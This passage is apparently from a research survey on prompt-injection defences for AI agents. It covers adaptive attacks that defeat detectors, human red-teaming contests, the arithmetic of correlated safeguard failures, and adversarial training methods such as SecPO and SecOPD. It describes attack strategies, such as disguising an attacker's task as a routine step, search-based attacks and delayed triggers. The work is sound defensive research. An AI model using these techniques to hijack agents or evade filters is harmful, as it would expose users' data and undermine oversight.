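With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attacker succeeded in at least 90% of cases against three of the four detectors. PIGuard did best, with an attack success rate of 71%, but it also cut the agent's benign utility from 74% to 39%. A filter that blocks so much ordinary material will stop some attacks by accident, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage at a tolerable false positive rate.

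Many of the successful injections contained nothing obviously harmful and no demand to disregard the user. They presented the attacker's task as a routine step in the user's own task, so a detector cannot easily catch them without also flagging a lot of normal office mail.

An adaptive attack may only revise its attempts, or it may also use information about the defence, and MELON was tested against both kinds. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares the tool calls from the two runs. On Llama-3.3-70B, a search that revised its attempts without information about this mechanism succeeded in 76% of cases. When the attacker model had that information, it found injections that affected the two runs differently, and its success rate rose to 95%.

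DataSentinel, which trains its detection model against simulated attacks, also failed. The attacker had to turn a sentiment-analysis task into spam detection, or the reverse, while the detector still repeated its secret key. The hijacked model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. In the example that Nasr and colleagues give, the attack redefined the user's task instead of adding a separate one, and DataSentinel was already weak against attacks of that type.

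A static test can reveal little about how well a model resists an adaptive attacker. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence, 75% with Prompt Guard 2 and 49% with PIGuard.

In the human part of the study, more than 500 people competed in 40 challenges drawn from AgentDojo. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they didn't know which model they faced or whether a defence was in place. People and the automated search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them with up to 800 queries. Three people tried all 29; the best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

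Pooling hundreds of people in this way measures what a determined crowd can do, but gives little information about a typical attacker. In one MELON challenge against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on, the defence lowered the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. The challenge still counts as broken, even though each attempt became much less likely to succeed. The claim that competitors beat every challenge also fits poorly with the published tables, which list a success rate of 0.0% for GPT-5 in the ProtectAI challenge, though that figure may be a very small number rounded down.

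Comparing submission rates can mislead too. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 9.3% without Prompt Guard 2 and 23.8% with it. A detector that only blocks text is unlikely to help the attacker, so the difference probably comes from who took part and how hard they tried.

Other researchers have since found the same gap between static and revised attacks. In *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defences, an attack that changes strategy in response to feedback outperformed static attacks against nearly every defence.

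### The arithmetic of combined layers

A developer might hope that a filter and a trained model have different weaknesses. Suppose the filter misses 10% of attacks and the model obeys 5% of attacks when no filter is present. Multiplying the two rates gives a success rate against both defences of 0.5%, or one attack in 200.

Multiplying the two rates gives the correct joint rate only if the model and the filter fail independently. If the filter misses every attack that the model obeys, the joint rate is 5% and the filter has prevented nothing. If it catches all of those attacks, the joint rate is zero. The two individual rates are consistent with any joint rate between 0% and 5%.

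Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the joint rate as

$$P = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which an attack gets past each layer, and ρ is the correlation between the two failures. ρ is zero when the failures are independent and positive when the same attacks tend to pass both layers. In the example, the square root is about 0.065, so a correlation of 0.3 gives a joint rate of 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.065, or about 2.5%, five times the rate if the failures were independent. The joint rate reaches its maximum of 5% when ρ is about 0.69.

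Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often layers fail together on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their failures were independent. The failures of judges from different companies overlapped only slightly less. A set of 174 fixed text patterns missed 13.4% of the actions, and 1.3% got past both the patterns and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent.

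The patterns helped because they fail for different reasons than a language model does, but they only work on material they were written for. They missed 52.9% on a separate collection of cloud-computing actions. Yang's tests had no adaptive attacker, and an attacker who knows the patterns can avoid them.

A trained assistant and a filter model are more like Yang's two judges, since both have to interpret the same text. Gupta and Tembey's results with PIShield also suggest that the two defences' failures are positively correlated, because that detector was worse at recognising the attacks that succeeded.

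The arithmetic so far assumes a fixed set of attacks. An attacker who searches for injections that get past the combined system changes that set, and so changes both individual rates. If the search produces injections that the filter misses 90% of the time and the model follows 60% of the time, the joint rate is 54% even if the failures are independent. A single change in wording can raise both rates, because when an injection resembles a routine part of the user's task, the filter is less likely to detect it and the model is more likely to follow it.

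The Meta-SecAlign columns in the table above report a direct test of a trained model behind a filter. With PIGuard as the filter, none of the static attacks succeeded, but the search succeeded in 64% of cases. Nasr and colleagues say their attacks also got past several filters at once, but give no separate figures for this.

Testing layers one at a time can make the whole system look safer than it is. Alotaibi and Ahmed put up to seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B and attacked them with jailbreaks. They first attacked each safeguard separately and counted the harmful requests on which all of them failed, which gave an estimate that already allowed for shared weaknesses. When they attacked six safeguards assembled into one system, the failure rate was 10 percentage points higher than this estimate. Adding a strong guard model as a seventh layer cut the failure rate to 2.3%, but the guard model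 alone had a rate of 3.0%, so the other six contributed almost nothing measurable. A different kind of attack raised the guard model's own failure rate to 19%. The target was an old, weakly protected model, and jailbreaks aren't injections, but the same testing method would suit injection defences just as well.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) defends layering because an attacker has to evade several unrelated mechanisms at once. An injection does have to get past every layer, so adding a second layer that only blocks text can't make attacks easier, but how much harder it makes them has to be measured. Adding PIGuard to Meta-SecAlign lowered the searched success rate from 96% to 64% and raised the median number of queries from 37 to 93, but it also reduced the agent's benign utility by nearly half. Adding Prompt Guard 2 instead reduced utility by only 5 points, but lowered the success rate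 by just one point.

### Do real attackers have this much feedback and budget?

A reasonable objection to experiments that give the attacker hundreds of attempts and a score for each is that such attackers are rare. Someone who emails a stranger's mailbox usually doesn't see what happens next, and doesn't know what the user asked, which other emails are in the mailbox or how confident a detector was.

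Nasr and colleagues reply that they set out to learn whether a defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. Security researchers traditionally assume that an attacker knows the design and has ample computing power, so that a system's safety doesn't depend on its opponents lacking either. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can rely on being hard to compute a way around, as encryption does, but only if breaking it would take more computation than anyone has available, rather than a day on a cluster of rented processors.

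This is a good reason not to call these defences secure. It is less useful to a developer estimating how many users will lose a document next year, because a defence that makes attacks ten times as expensive can still reduce those losses. None of these studies measured what attackers spend or how much they can observe, so we can't infer from them how common successful attacks would be.

The attacks in the experiments needed fewer attempts than the objection suggests. With the trained model or any of the filters in place, the median successful search in Nasr and colleagues' tests took between 13 and 110 queries, which a company or a hobbyist could easily run. Deep and colleagues' attacker made ten attempts per round to extract three secrets from a system prompt, and got all three from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 within 10 rounds.

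A lack of feedback is a more serious obstacle for attackers. Jain and colleagues' attacker had no success without feedback, and even partial feedback can help. When Kurakin and colleagues let an attacker running on Gemini 3.8 Flash read the defending model's private reasoning, the attacker's success rate against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries rose from 0% to 8%. Developers who hide an agent's reasoning and a filter's scores therefore deprive attackers of useful feedback.

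An attacker doesn't need feedback from the victim if they can get it elsewhere. Anyone can open an account with a publicly available assistant and test emails on their own mailbox. Jain and colleagues' replay experiment gives an idea of how well such practice carries over. They took the inputs from 62 successful contests and sent them again unchanged. The inputs worked 67% of the time against the model they had originally beaten and 12% of the time against the other two models. Practising on the right model therefore matters much more than watching the victim. But the replays kept the same task and surrounding text, whereas a real user's mailbox would differ from the attacker's, so the success rate there would probably be lower than 67%.

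The company that runs the assistant could also notice an attacker practising, because one account would produce hundreds of similar failed injections. The automated searches faced no defender who could slow them down or close the account. Jain and colleagues provide limited evidence on this. On three scenarios, letting the defender remember earlier rounds lowered the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%. An attacker with a copy of an open model can practise without anyone else seeing the attempts.

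Attackers' abilities are also changing. In Kurakin and colleagues' main comparison, after 150 queries, attackers using three versions of Gemini Flash had never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, while an attacker using Argon itself had succeeded in 13% of scenarios. A developer who tested only with the weaker attackers would have reported a success rate of zero. The agents under attack ran without outside filters, and the attackers' goals were harmless, which may have made them easier to achieve than harmful ones. In a separate test, Gemini 3.6 Flash ran with all of its usual outside defences, and an attacker using the open model GLM-5.3 succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo cases within 25 queries.

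Many attackers will never search for an input that gets past the defence. Someone who plants the same copied text on thousands of web pages is running a static attack, and Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are useful against such attackers. An attacker who wants one particular document has more reason to test attacks beforehand.

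## Adversarial training with the attack inside the training loop

StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train a model on injections that follow a few fixed patterns, and Nasr and colleagues defeated both by searching for injections outside those patterns. A developer can run such a search during training and train the model on the injections it finds. This is adversarial training in the strict sense, and it comes from work on image classifiers.

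### Training on the worst input

Changes to an image's pixels that are too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake one object for another. In 2015 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained classifiers on images altered in this way, and in 2018 Madry and colleagues stated the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\operatorname{mean}_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\delta\in S}\;L(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

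The symbols mean the following:

- x is an image, and y is its correct label.
- δ is a change to the image, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as shifting each pixel by a few percent at most.
- L is the loss, which is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability.
- θ stands for the classifier's weights.

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed change to each image that most increases the current classifier's loss. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. The new weights are vulnerable to different changes, so the search starts again with the next batch. DataSentinel's game between an attacker and a detection model has the same form.

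If the search always found the worst change, a low loss would mean that no allowed change could fool the classifier on the training images. Real searches find bad changes but may miss the worst ones, so the strength of the search limits how much protection the training gives.

For prompt injection, x is the trusted prompt with its data, and δ is the text that the attacker adds to the data. The set S is far larger than for images, because an attacker can write anything in an email, and the added text does not have to go unnoticed.

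### Why text is slow to search

An attacker can raise or lower a pixel's brightness slightly. The gradient gives the best direction for every pixel at once, and a few small steps usually produce a strong attack. A token can't be changed slightly, because no token lies halfway between "send" and "forward". GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then runs the model on each candidate to see which one helps.

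Gong, Liu and Wang (2026) estimate in *LocalAlign* that searching for attacks inside the training loop would increase the computation needed for training by more than four orders of magnitude. They judged this impractical and instead made the attacker's target answers harder to reject. In their later SecPO paper (October 2026), Chen and colleagues estimate that even the fastest gradient attacks take about one processor-minute per example. For their 19,157 training examples, that would be about 320 processor-hours.

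They also tried treating text as continuous, like an image, by inserting ten adjustable vectors into each injection and letting the gradient move them freely, whether or not they matched real tokens. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained this way followed 2.2% to 7.0% of fixed injections, compared with 1.8% after ordinary Meta-SecAlign training. Some versions also lost a lot of ability. One scored 25.9% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 46.5% for the undefended model. This may be partly because the model was learning to resist inputs that no attacker could type.

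Another option is to train an attacker model by reinforcement learning alongside the defender, which adds a second compute-intensive training run. The attacker can also produce attacks with too little variety. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), such an attacker converged on two templates, and training the defender on them gave no protection against other strategies.

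### How SecPO finds its training attacks

SecPO uses a search guided by language models, which needs neither gradients nor a specially trained attacker. It builds on PAIR, a method that researchers first used for jailbreaking. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The training program takes a batch of ordinary tasks with data, and assigns each one a second task as the injected request, as in Meta-SecAlign.
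2. For each task it starts eight parallel searches, each with a different kind of opening, such as a claim of authority or of urgency.
3. The model in training, with its current weights, answers all eight injected inputs. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each answer from 1 to 10 for how far it follows the injected request, and suggests improvements to the attack.
4. An attacker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reads the recent attempts with their answers and scores, and writes eight new versions. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model has answered 240 versions.
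5. The program keeps the highest-scoring version for each task and updates the weights on the whole batch. The next search faces the updated model.

The search keeps the best version of the injection even if the model resisted it. In one published example, the user wants a program that finds prime numbers, and the injected task is to make an anagram. The search found an injection that presents the anagram as a final check on the user's task. The preferred answer is the prime-number program alone, and the rejected answer is the anagram. Nasr and colleagues' successful attacks often used the same disguise, which Meta-SecAlign's fixed patterns didn't include.

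For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the whole run took 18 hours on 16 high-end Nvidia H200 processors. Eight trained the model, and eight produced its answers to the attacks. The total of 288 processor-hours is only slightly below the estimate for gradient searches alone, and it excludes the computing behind the two Gemini models. With 240 attempts for each of 19,157 examples, the model answered about 4.6 million injected inputs, and Gemini scored every answer. The method is practical mainly because commercial providers can process thousands of such requests at once.

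Other developers can skip the search by training on injections it has already found, which Chen and colleagues call offline adversarial training. They saved the winning injections and used them to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, in seven hours on eight H200s. SecPO's headline results come from this larger model. No search was run against it during training, and the injections it was trained on came from attacks on a smaller model made by a different company.

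### Changing what the loss compares with

SecPO also changes the DPO loss, which measures how far training has moved the model from a frozen, undefended copy. Staying near the copy protects the model's existing abilities when developers train it to be more helpful. Under certain assumptions, minimising the DPO loss is the same as maximising a reward for preferred answers minus a penalty for differing from the copy.

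In SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign, the copy receives the same injected input as the model in training. In the mailbox example, an undefended copy that reads the stranger's email is likely to forward the document. The penalty then pushes the model in training to keep some of that tendency, which partly counteracts the training.

SecPO gives the copy the clean input instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x_{\text{clean}})}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x_{\text{clean}})}\right]\right)$$

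Here x_inj is the input with the injection, and x_clean is the same input without it. As in SecAlign's loss, y_w is the secure answer, y_l is the hijacked answer, π_θ is the model being trained, and π_ref is its frozen copy.

An ideal model would answer as if the injection were absent. Nobody has such a model, but a developer who planted the injections also has the clean inputs. The developer can compute the ideal model's probabilities by running the undefended copy on those inputs. This works only in training, because a deployed assistant has no clean version of a stranger's email.

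The effect on a single training pair depends on how strongly the injection sways the undefended copy:

$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x_{\text{inj}})}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x_{\text{clean}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x_{\text{clean}})}$$

Suppose the hijacked answer's log-probability is 5 higher than the secure answer's when the injection is present, and 15 lower when it is absent. The injection shifts the copy's preference by Δ = 20. With β = 0.1, the scaled shift βΔ is 2. The margin in SecPO's loss is the DPO margin minus this scaled shift. When training starts, the DPO margin is 0, so the SecPO margin is −2.

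The size of the loss's slope at a margin m is σ(−m), which is 0.5 for DPO and about 0.881 for SecPO. The general ratio between the two is

$$\frac{\sigma(-m_{\text{SecPO}})}{\sigma(-m_{\text{DPO}})}=\frac{1+e^{\,m_{\text{DPO}}}}{1+e^{\,m_{\text{DPO}}-\beta\Delta}}$$

With m_DPO = 0 and βΔ = 2, this is 2/1.135, so the pair's gradient is 1.76 times as large as under DPO. If the injection doesn't sway the copy, Δ = 0 and the gradient is the same size under both losses.

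The gap widens during training. When the DPO margin reaches 2, the model prefers the secure answer as strongly as the undefended copy does on clean mail. By then, DPO's slope has fallen to 0.12 while SecPO's is still 0.5, so the same pair produces a gradient 4.2 times as large under SecPO.

For any single pair, DPO and SecPO push the model's weights in the same direction. They differ only in how much each pair counts, and with SecPO, the injections that fool the undefended model count most. Raising the learning rate would instead strengthen every pair equally. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on fixed injections, DPO lowered the average log-probability of the hijacked answers to about −400 and SecPO lowered it to about −700. SecPO moved the weights only slightly further from their starting values than DPO did.

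The proof that SecPO trains toward the ideal model assumes that preferences between answers follow a particular statistical pattern. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that SecPO's training pairs may not fit this pattern because their labels are fixed, so the case for the loss depends on the experiments.

### The gain from the attacks and the gain from the loss

To separate the two changes, Chen and colleagues trained each model in three ways and attacked it with three kinds of adaptive search, using 1,024 cases from Zverev and colleagues' dataset of unrelated questions. The first is the model-guided genetic search that Nasr and colleagues used. The second is a tree search, which branches out from promising attempts and drops the rest. Both could make up to 800 attempts per case. The third, PISmith, uses reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker model against each defended model, then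 makes ten attempts per case.

| Model and attack | DPO, fixed injections | DPO, searched injections | SecPO loss, searched injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, genetic search | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama 8B, tree search | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama 8B, PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 27B, genetic search | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 27B, tree search | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
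| Qwen 27B, PISmith | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

The first column of results shows Meta-SecAlign. Switching to searched injections cut the attack success rate by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, and the new loss cut it by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. The two changes helped about equally on Llama, but on Qwen the new loss helped more against the genetic and tree searches, perhaps because the training injections came from a search against Llama and suited Qwen less well.

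These factors measure only what the loss adds once the training attacks have improved. No model trained with the SecPO loss on fixed injections was tested against these three searches, so the loss's effect by itself is unclear. Such a model was tested on AgentDojo's static attack, where the loss alone lowered the success rate from 2.2% to 0.7%.

The 13.3% in the table is SecPO's worst result on Qwen, and it comes from the genetic search. The paper compares it with Meta-SecAlign's worst result, 94.0%, which comes from a different attack, PISmith. Meta-SecAlign's result under the genetic search is 93.7%, so using the same attack for both models barely changes the gap.

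Chen and colleagues describe all three test attacks as new to the model. But the genetic and tree searches closely resemble the search used in training, since in each a language model rewrites injections in response to scores. PISmith works differently, so its low success rates are better evidence that the protection carries over to other attacks.

Attackers in these tests don't have the model's weights. In a separate test on Llama, GCG, run separately against each model with the same budget, succeeded 5.8% of the time against SecPO and 8.7% against the model trained with DPO. An attack that uses the model's token vectors to imitate the input's delimiters succeeded 10.6% and 9.7% of the time, respectively, so the new loss didn't help there. The team has published the weights of its defended models, so anyone who attacks an assistant built on them has access to the weights, unlike the attackers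 in the main tests.

### SecPO on agents

The training examples are ordinary instructions with no tool use, but the protection carried over to agents. On the 80 AgentDojo cases that Nasr and colleagues had used, the genetic search with up to 800 attempts succeeded in 81.3% of cases against undefended Qwen3.6-27B, 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against SecPO. Nobody ran this test on a model trained on searched injections with the DPO loss, so it is unclear how much each of the two changes contributed to the improvement.

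The 8.8% is 7 cases out of 80, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6% to 17.2%. GPT-5.5 failed on 9 of the same 80 cases, so the test shows no real difference between the two models. The team's release page on Hugging Face, *Qwen3.6 27B Instruct SecPO*, reports 5.0%, or 4 cases. It also lists a lower learning rate than the paper does, so the two figures may come from separate training runs.

Chawin Sitawarin, who co-wrote SecPO, also worked on Nasr and colleagues' study, which makes it more likely that the attack was a faithful copy. As with Meta-SecAlign, the AgentDojo runs include a reminder of the user's request after the tool output, so the model had some help beyond its training.

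Among the attacks that succeeded, the median cost rose from $2.56 against Meta-SecAlign to $13.20 against SecPO, and the median number of attempts rose from 53 to 96. An attacker who wants one particular document could easily afford this. The larger gain is that the search failed in most cases, regardless of cost.

DTaP is a broader test, with 1,838 fixed attacks on agents in 12 kinds of work. Attacks succeeded 45.9% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 7.6% against SecPO. On the 481 cases where the injected request resembles the user's own, the rates were 55.1% and 12.3%. In one of these cases, the user asked for a patient's diagnosis and the injection asked for a plausible but wrong one. Meta-SecAlign gave a wrong diagnosis and SecPO gave the right one.

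Most of the attacks that still work present an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the agent also completed the user's task. In such a case, a mailbox user would receive a correct summary and have no reason to suspect that the agent had sent out the document.

SecPO also resisted instructions written on images, although its training used only text. An adaptive attack with 1,600 attempts never succeeded against it, but succeeded 77% to 100% of the time against Meta-SecAlign.

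Training with SecPO doesn't seem to reduce the models' ordinary ability much. Across six tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, Qwen's average rose from 88.9% undefended to 89.1% with SecPO, and Llama's rose from 46.9% to 47.5%. Qwen's benign utility rose from 89.7% to 90.7% on AgentDojo and stayed at 71.7% on AgentDyn, where an agent has to change its plans in response to what it reads. But AgentDyn has only 60 tasks, so a loss of several points could go undetected. Versions of Qwen that combined only one of the two changes with Meta-SecAlign's recipe scored 76.7% and 78.3% on AgentDyn. Either the difference is chance or using both changes slightly lowers utility.

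### SecOPD: scoring each token

Each of SecPO's training pairs contains one fully secure answer and one fully hijacked answer, but real answers are often a mixture of the two. For example, an assistant might summarise the mail correctly and then add a step to forward the document. DPO's two labels don't fit such an answer, and reinforcement learning that gives the whole answer one score would penalise the summary along with the forwarding.

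Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, therefore score every token separately. Their team overlaps with SecPO's, and their method appeared in August 2026, two months earlier. The model in training reads an injected input and writes its own answer, token by token. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the clean input, followed by the same answer, and computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The score for token z_t is

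$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_t\mid x_{\text{clean}},z_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid x_{\text{inj}},z_{<t})$$

where z_{<t} stands for the tokens before it. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

Suppose the model in training gives a word in the summary a probability of 0.4, and the frozen copy gives it 0.6. The word's score is log(0.6/0.4), or about +0.4. The next sentence starts responding to the stranger's request. The model in training gives its first word a probability of 0.8, but the copy, whose input does not include that request, gives it only 0.001. That word's score is log(0.001/0.8), or about −6.7. Training therefore leaves the summary almost unchanged and strongly discourages the model from turning to the stranger's task.

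The later words of the hijacked sentence may score less badly than the earlier ones, because the copy also receives the words before them. Once an answer contains most of a sentence about forwarding a document, even a model that never read the stranger's email can predict how it ends. Much of the useful signal should therefore come from the few tokens where the answer first departs from the user's task.

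This technique is called on-policy distillation, because the model learns from another model's probabilities ("distillation") on answers it wrote itself ("on-policy"). SecOPD needs neither a judge model nor stored answers, and it also scores the private reasoning that some models write before they answer. Its injections follow the same simple patterns as Meta-SecAlign's, with no attack search, so strictly speaking it isn't adversarial training.

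On Qwen3.6-27B, the PISmith attack succeeded 97.9% of the time against the undefended model, 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% against SecOPD. It succeeded 61.2% of the time against a model that Peng and colleagues trained with one score per answer. That model was trained on a different mix of injections than SecOPD, so SecOPD's token-level scoring may not explain the whole difference between them.

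SecOPD helped agents less. AgentDojo's static attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against SecOPD, 5.5% against Meta-SecAlign and 0.7% against the model with one score per answer. SecOPD matched the undefended model's average utility of 88.1% over seven benchmarks, while the model with one score per answer averaged 83.1%. When AgentDojo's data contained an attack, however, SecOPD completed 79.8% of the users' tasks and Meta-SecAlign completed 90.7%, so a model can ignore an injection and still fail to do what the user asked.

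When Chen and colleagues ran a different attack on SecOPD, the genetic search with 800 attempts per case, it succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the earlier attack. A low success rate for one adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist another. They then repeated SecOPD's training with SecPO's searched injections in place of the simple ones and left the rest of the data unchanged. The genetic search's success rate fell to 34.4% and PISmith's to 0.4%. This is further evidence for training on searched attacks, since the improvement doesn't depend on SecPO's loss.

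### Conditions the tests left out

The defended versions of Qwen faced the strongest attacks with reasoning switched off. SecPO disables it throughout training and testing on Qwen. SecOPD is meant for reasoning models, but according to the released model's Hugging Face page, *Qwen3.6 27B SecOPD*, the PISmith test ran without it. Reasoning may make a large difference. On the same six static attacks, the attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign is 2.9% in the SecPO paper, with reasoning off, and 28.9% in the SecOPD paper, with reasoning on. The two papers also use different judges, which may explain part of the gap, but SecPO's figures shouldn't be assumed to apply to a model that reasons.

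Both methods also depend on the application's labels for trusted and untrusted text. If software pastes the stranger's email into the user's message, the training offers no protection. If the user wants the assistant to follow Anna's email, the application needs another way to give that email authority.

The people who built the defences ran the tests, and no independent team seems to have repeated them or published a targeted attack on either model. The closest outside support is *Erase the Injected Region* (2026), which uses the same approach against injections in images and other media. It also uses a frozen model to process the input with the injection removed and supply the probabilities for training. This supports the approach but doesn't check SecPO's or SecOPD's results.

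An outside test of SecPO and SecOPD might begin with an attack that worked on the older Meta-SecAlign. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), the injected instruction takes effect only when the user later sends a certain kind of message. Across 2,002 AgentDojo runs, the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign never obeyed the instruction when the untrusted data arrived, but it carried out the attacker's task in 11.8% of runs when the later message came. By then the instruction was part of the conversation's history, and the new message came from the user. Like Meta-SecAlign, SecPO and SecOPD train on single exchanges, so they may have the same weakness.

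## Which attacks to train on, and what the training costs in ability

The choice of training attacks matters as well as the training method, as SecOPD's gain from searched injections showed. Developers want a model to learn that instructions in the data have no authority. But if every planted instruction comes at the end of the input, or contains the word "ignore", the model can do just as well in training by distrusting the end of the input or that word. Such a rule, which researchers call a shortcut, fails on attacks that lack the feature and on harmless text that has it.

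### Shortcuts in trained defences

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested whether Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B learned any of three shortcuts when trained with StruQ and SecAlign. The tests contained no attacks, so a sound model should have answered normally.

One experiment tested whether position matters by putting two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and asking the model to answer both. The table shows how often the model left a question from MMLU, the general knowledge test, unanswered.

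| Model | First question unanswered | Second question unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, undefended | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, undefended | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

These figures include every reply from which the scoring program could not extract an answer, so some may be garbled replies rather than refusals. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the undefended models received the questions in pairs or one at a time. The safest comparison is therefore between the same defended model's results on the two questions.

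The Mistral results are better evidence of a position shortcut than the Llama results. On Llama, the second question was in the part of the input that StruQ and SecAlign reserve for untrusted data, and both defences train the model not to answer questions there. On Mistral, both questions were in the user's instruction. With five questions per prompt, Mistral with StruQ answered far fewer of the questions after the first, while the undefended model kept answering.

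A good explanation is that SecAlign's training always put the injected request at the end. Li and colleagues did not test Meta-SecAlign, so their results don't show how well its fix for this flaw works.

The evidence for a second shortcut, distrust of particular words, is weaker. Models were asked whether each of 113 harmless prompts was an injection. Each prompt contained three words that are common in attacks. Llama with SecAlign labelled 15.9% as injections, compared with 7.1% for undefended Llama, but Mistral with SecAlign labelled none. The abstract's figure of up to 50% more false refusals from a single trigger word comes from LakeraGuard, a separate filter, on the prompts with three such words. StruQ and SecAlign train models to do a user's task, not to classify prompts, so a wrong label here doesn't mean that the model would have refused to help.

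Li and colleagues also report that the defended models do badly on topics missing from their training data. SecAlign, for example, lowered Mistral's average score on three exams from 23.3% to 10.1%. They describe this as a test with single questions, but five of its six averages match those from the two-question test. The position of the questions may therefore account for most of the drop.

### More successful attacks, less robust models

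Training on varied attacks should make shortcuts less useful, and an automated attacker can write thousands of such attacks. He et al., who developed PIPETTE, asked whether the attacker that succeeds most often also provides the best training data.

Researchers compared PISmith and RL-Hammer, two methods that train an attacker model by reinforcement learning. Both attacked undefended models on 560 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task from AgentDyn, and the researchers saved every injection that worked. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the combinations and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. On Llama-3.1-8B the success rates were close, at 27.32% for PISmith and 25.18% for RL-Hammer.

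The researchers then trained the models on each collection in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model is given attacked data and learns to copy the actions that the undefended model took on clean data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the attacked tasks itself and is rewarded when it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

The researchers tested the trained models on 40 AgentDojo cases, using three attacks not used in training. These were a static attack that forges the chat format, a tree search and a genetic search. A model's worst-case attack success rate is its highest rate across the three attacks. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B had a worst-case rate of 47.5% when trained on PISmith's injections and 27.5% when trained on RL-Hammer's. Training on PISmith's injections also produced the less robust model in both Llama comparisons, but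 not when the researchers trained Qwen by supervised fine-tuning.

Each case counts for 2.5 percentage points, so the large gap on Qwen is 8 cases and the other three are one or two cases each. These results are good evidence that a higher success rate doesn't guarantee better training data, but they don't show that more successful attackers usually provide worse data.

He and colleagues attribute the result to mode collapse, in which an attacker model finds one approach that works and reuses it for every task. Both methods try to prevent this by rewarding variety in the text of the attacks. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their attacker earned this reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text, without changing its strategy. A defender that trains on many rewordings of one strategy may learn to resist only that strategy.

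### Counting strategies instead of wordings

PIPETTE therefore measures variety in how the injections work. For each successful injection, a language model writes short descriptions of how the text redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. For example, the text might claim that the user's task is finished, or present the attacker's request as an item on the agent's own to-do list. A single injection can do both.

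Software turns each description into a vector. An algorithm then builds a dictionary of strategies, a set of 32 vectors chosen so that a weighted sum of a few of them approximates the vector of any given description. To check whether a new injection uses a new strategy, the software finds the dictionary entries that best approximate its description, and another language model grades how fully those entries explain the injection. The grade, E, runs from 0 for an unfamiliar strategy to 1 for one the dictionary fully covers.

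PIPETTE's attacker receives the usual reward for success plus a reward for novelty:

$$r_{\text{new}} = s\,(1-E)$$

Here s is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it fails. A working injection with E = 0.25 gets a reward of 0.75, while a working copy of a known strategy gets almost nothing. A failed injection gets zero however unusual it is, so the attacker isn't rewarded for writing nonsense. Every 25 training steps, the software rebuilds the dictionary to include new strategies along with the old ones, which stops the attacker from getting the reward by returning to an earlier strategy.

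The same grade supports the explanation of mode collapse. Early in training, RL-Hammer's strategies stopped explaining any more of an unseen set of attacks, with average grades of about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PIPETTE's attacker reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama. However, nobody has checked the grading model against human judgments.

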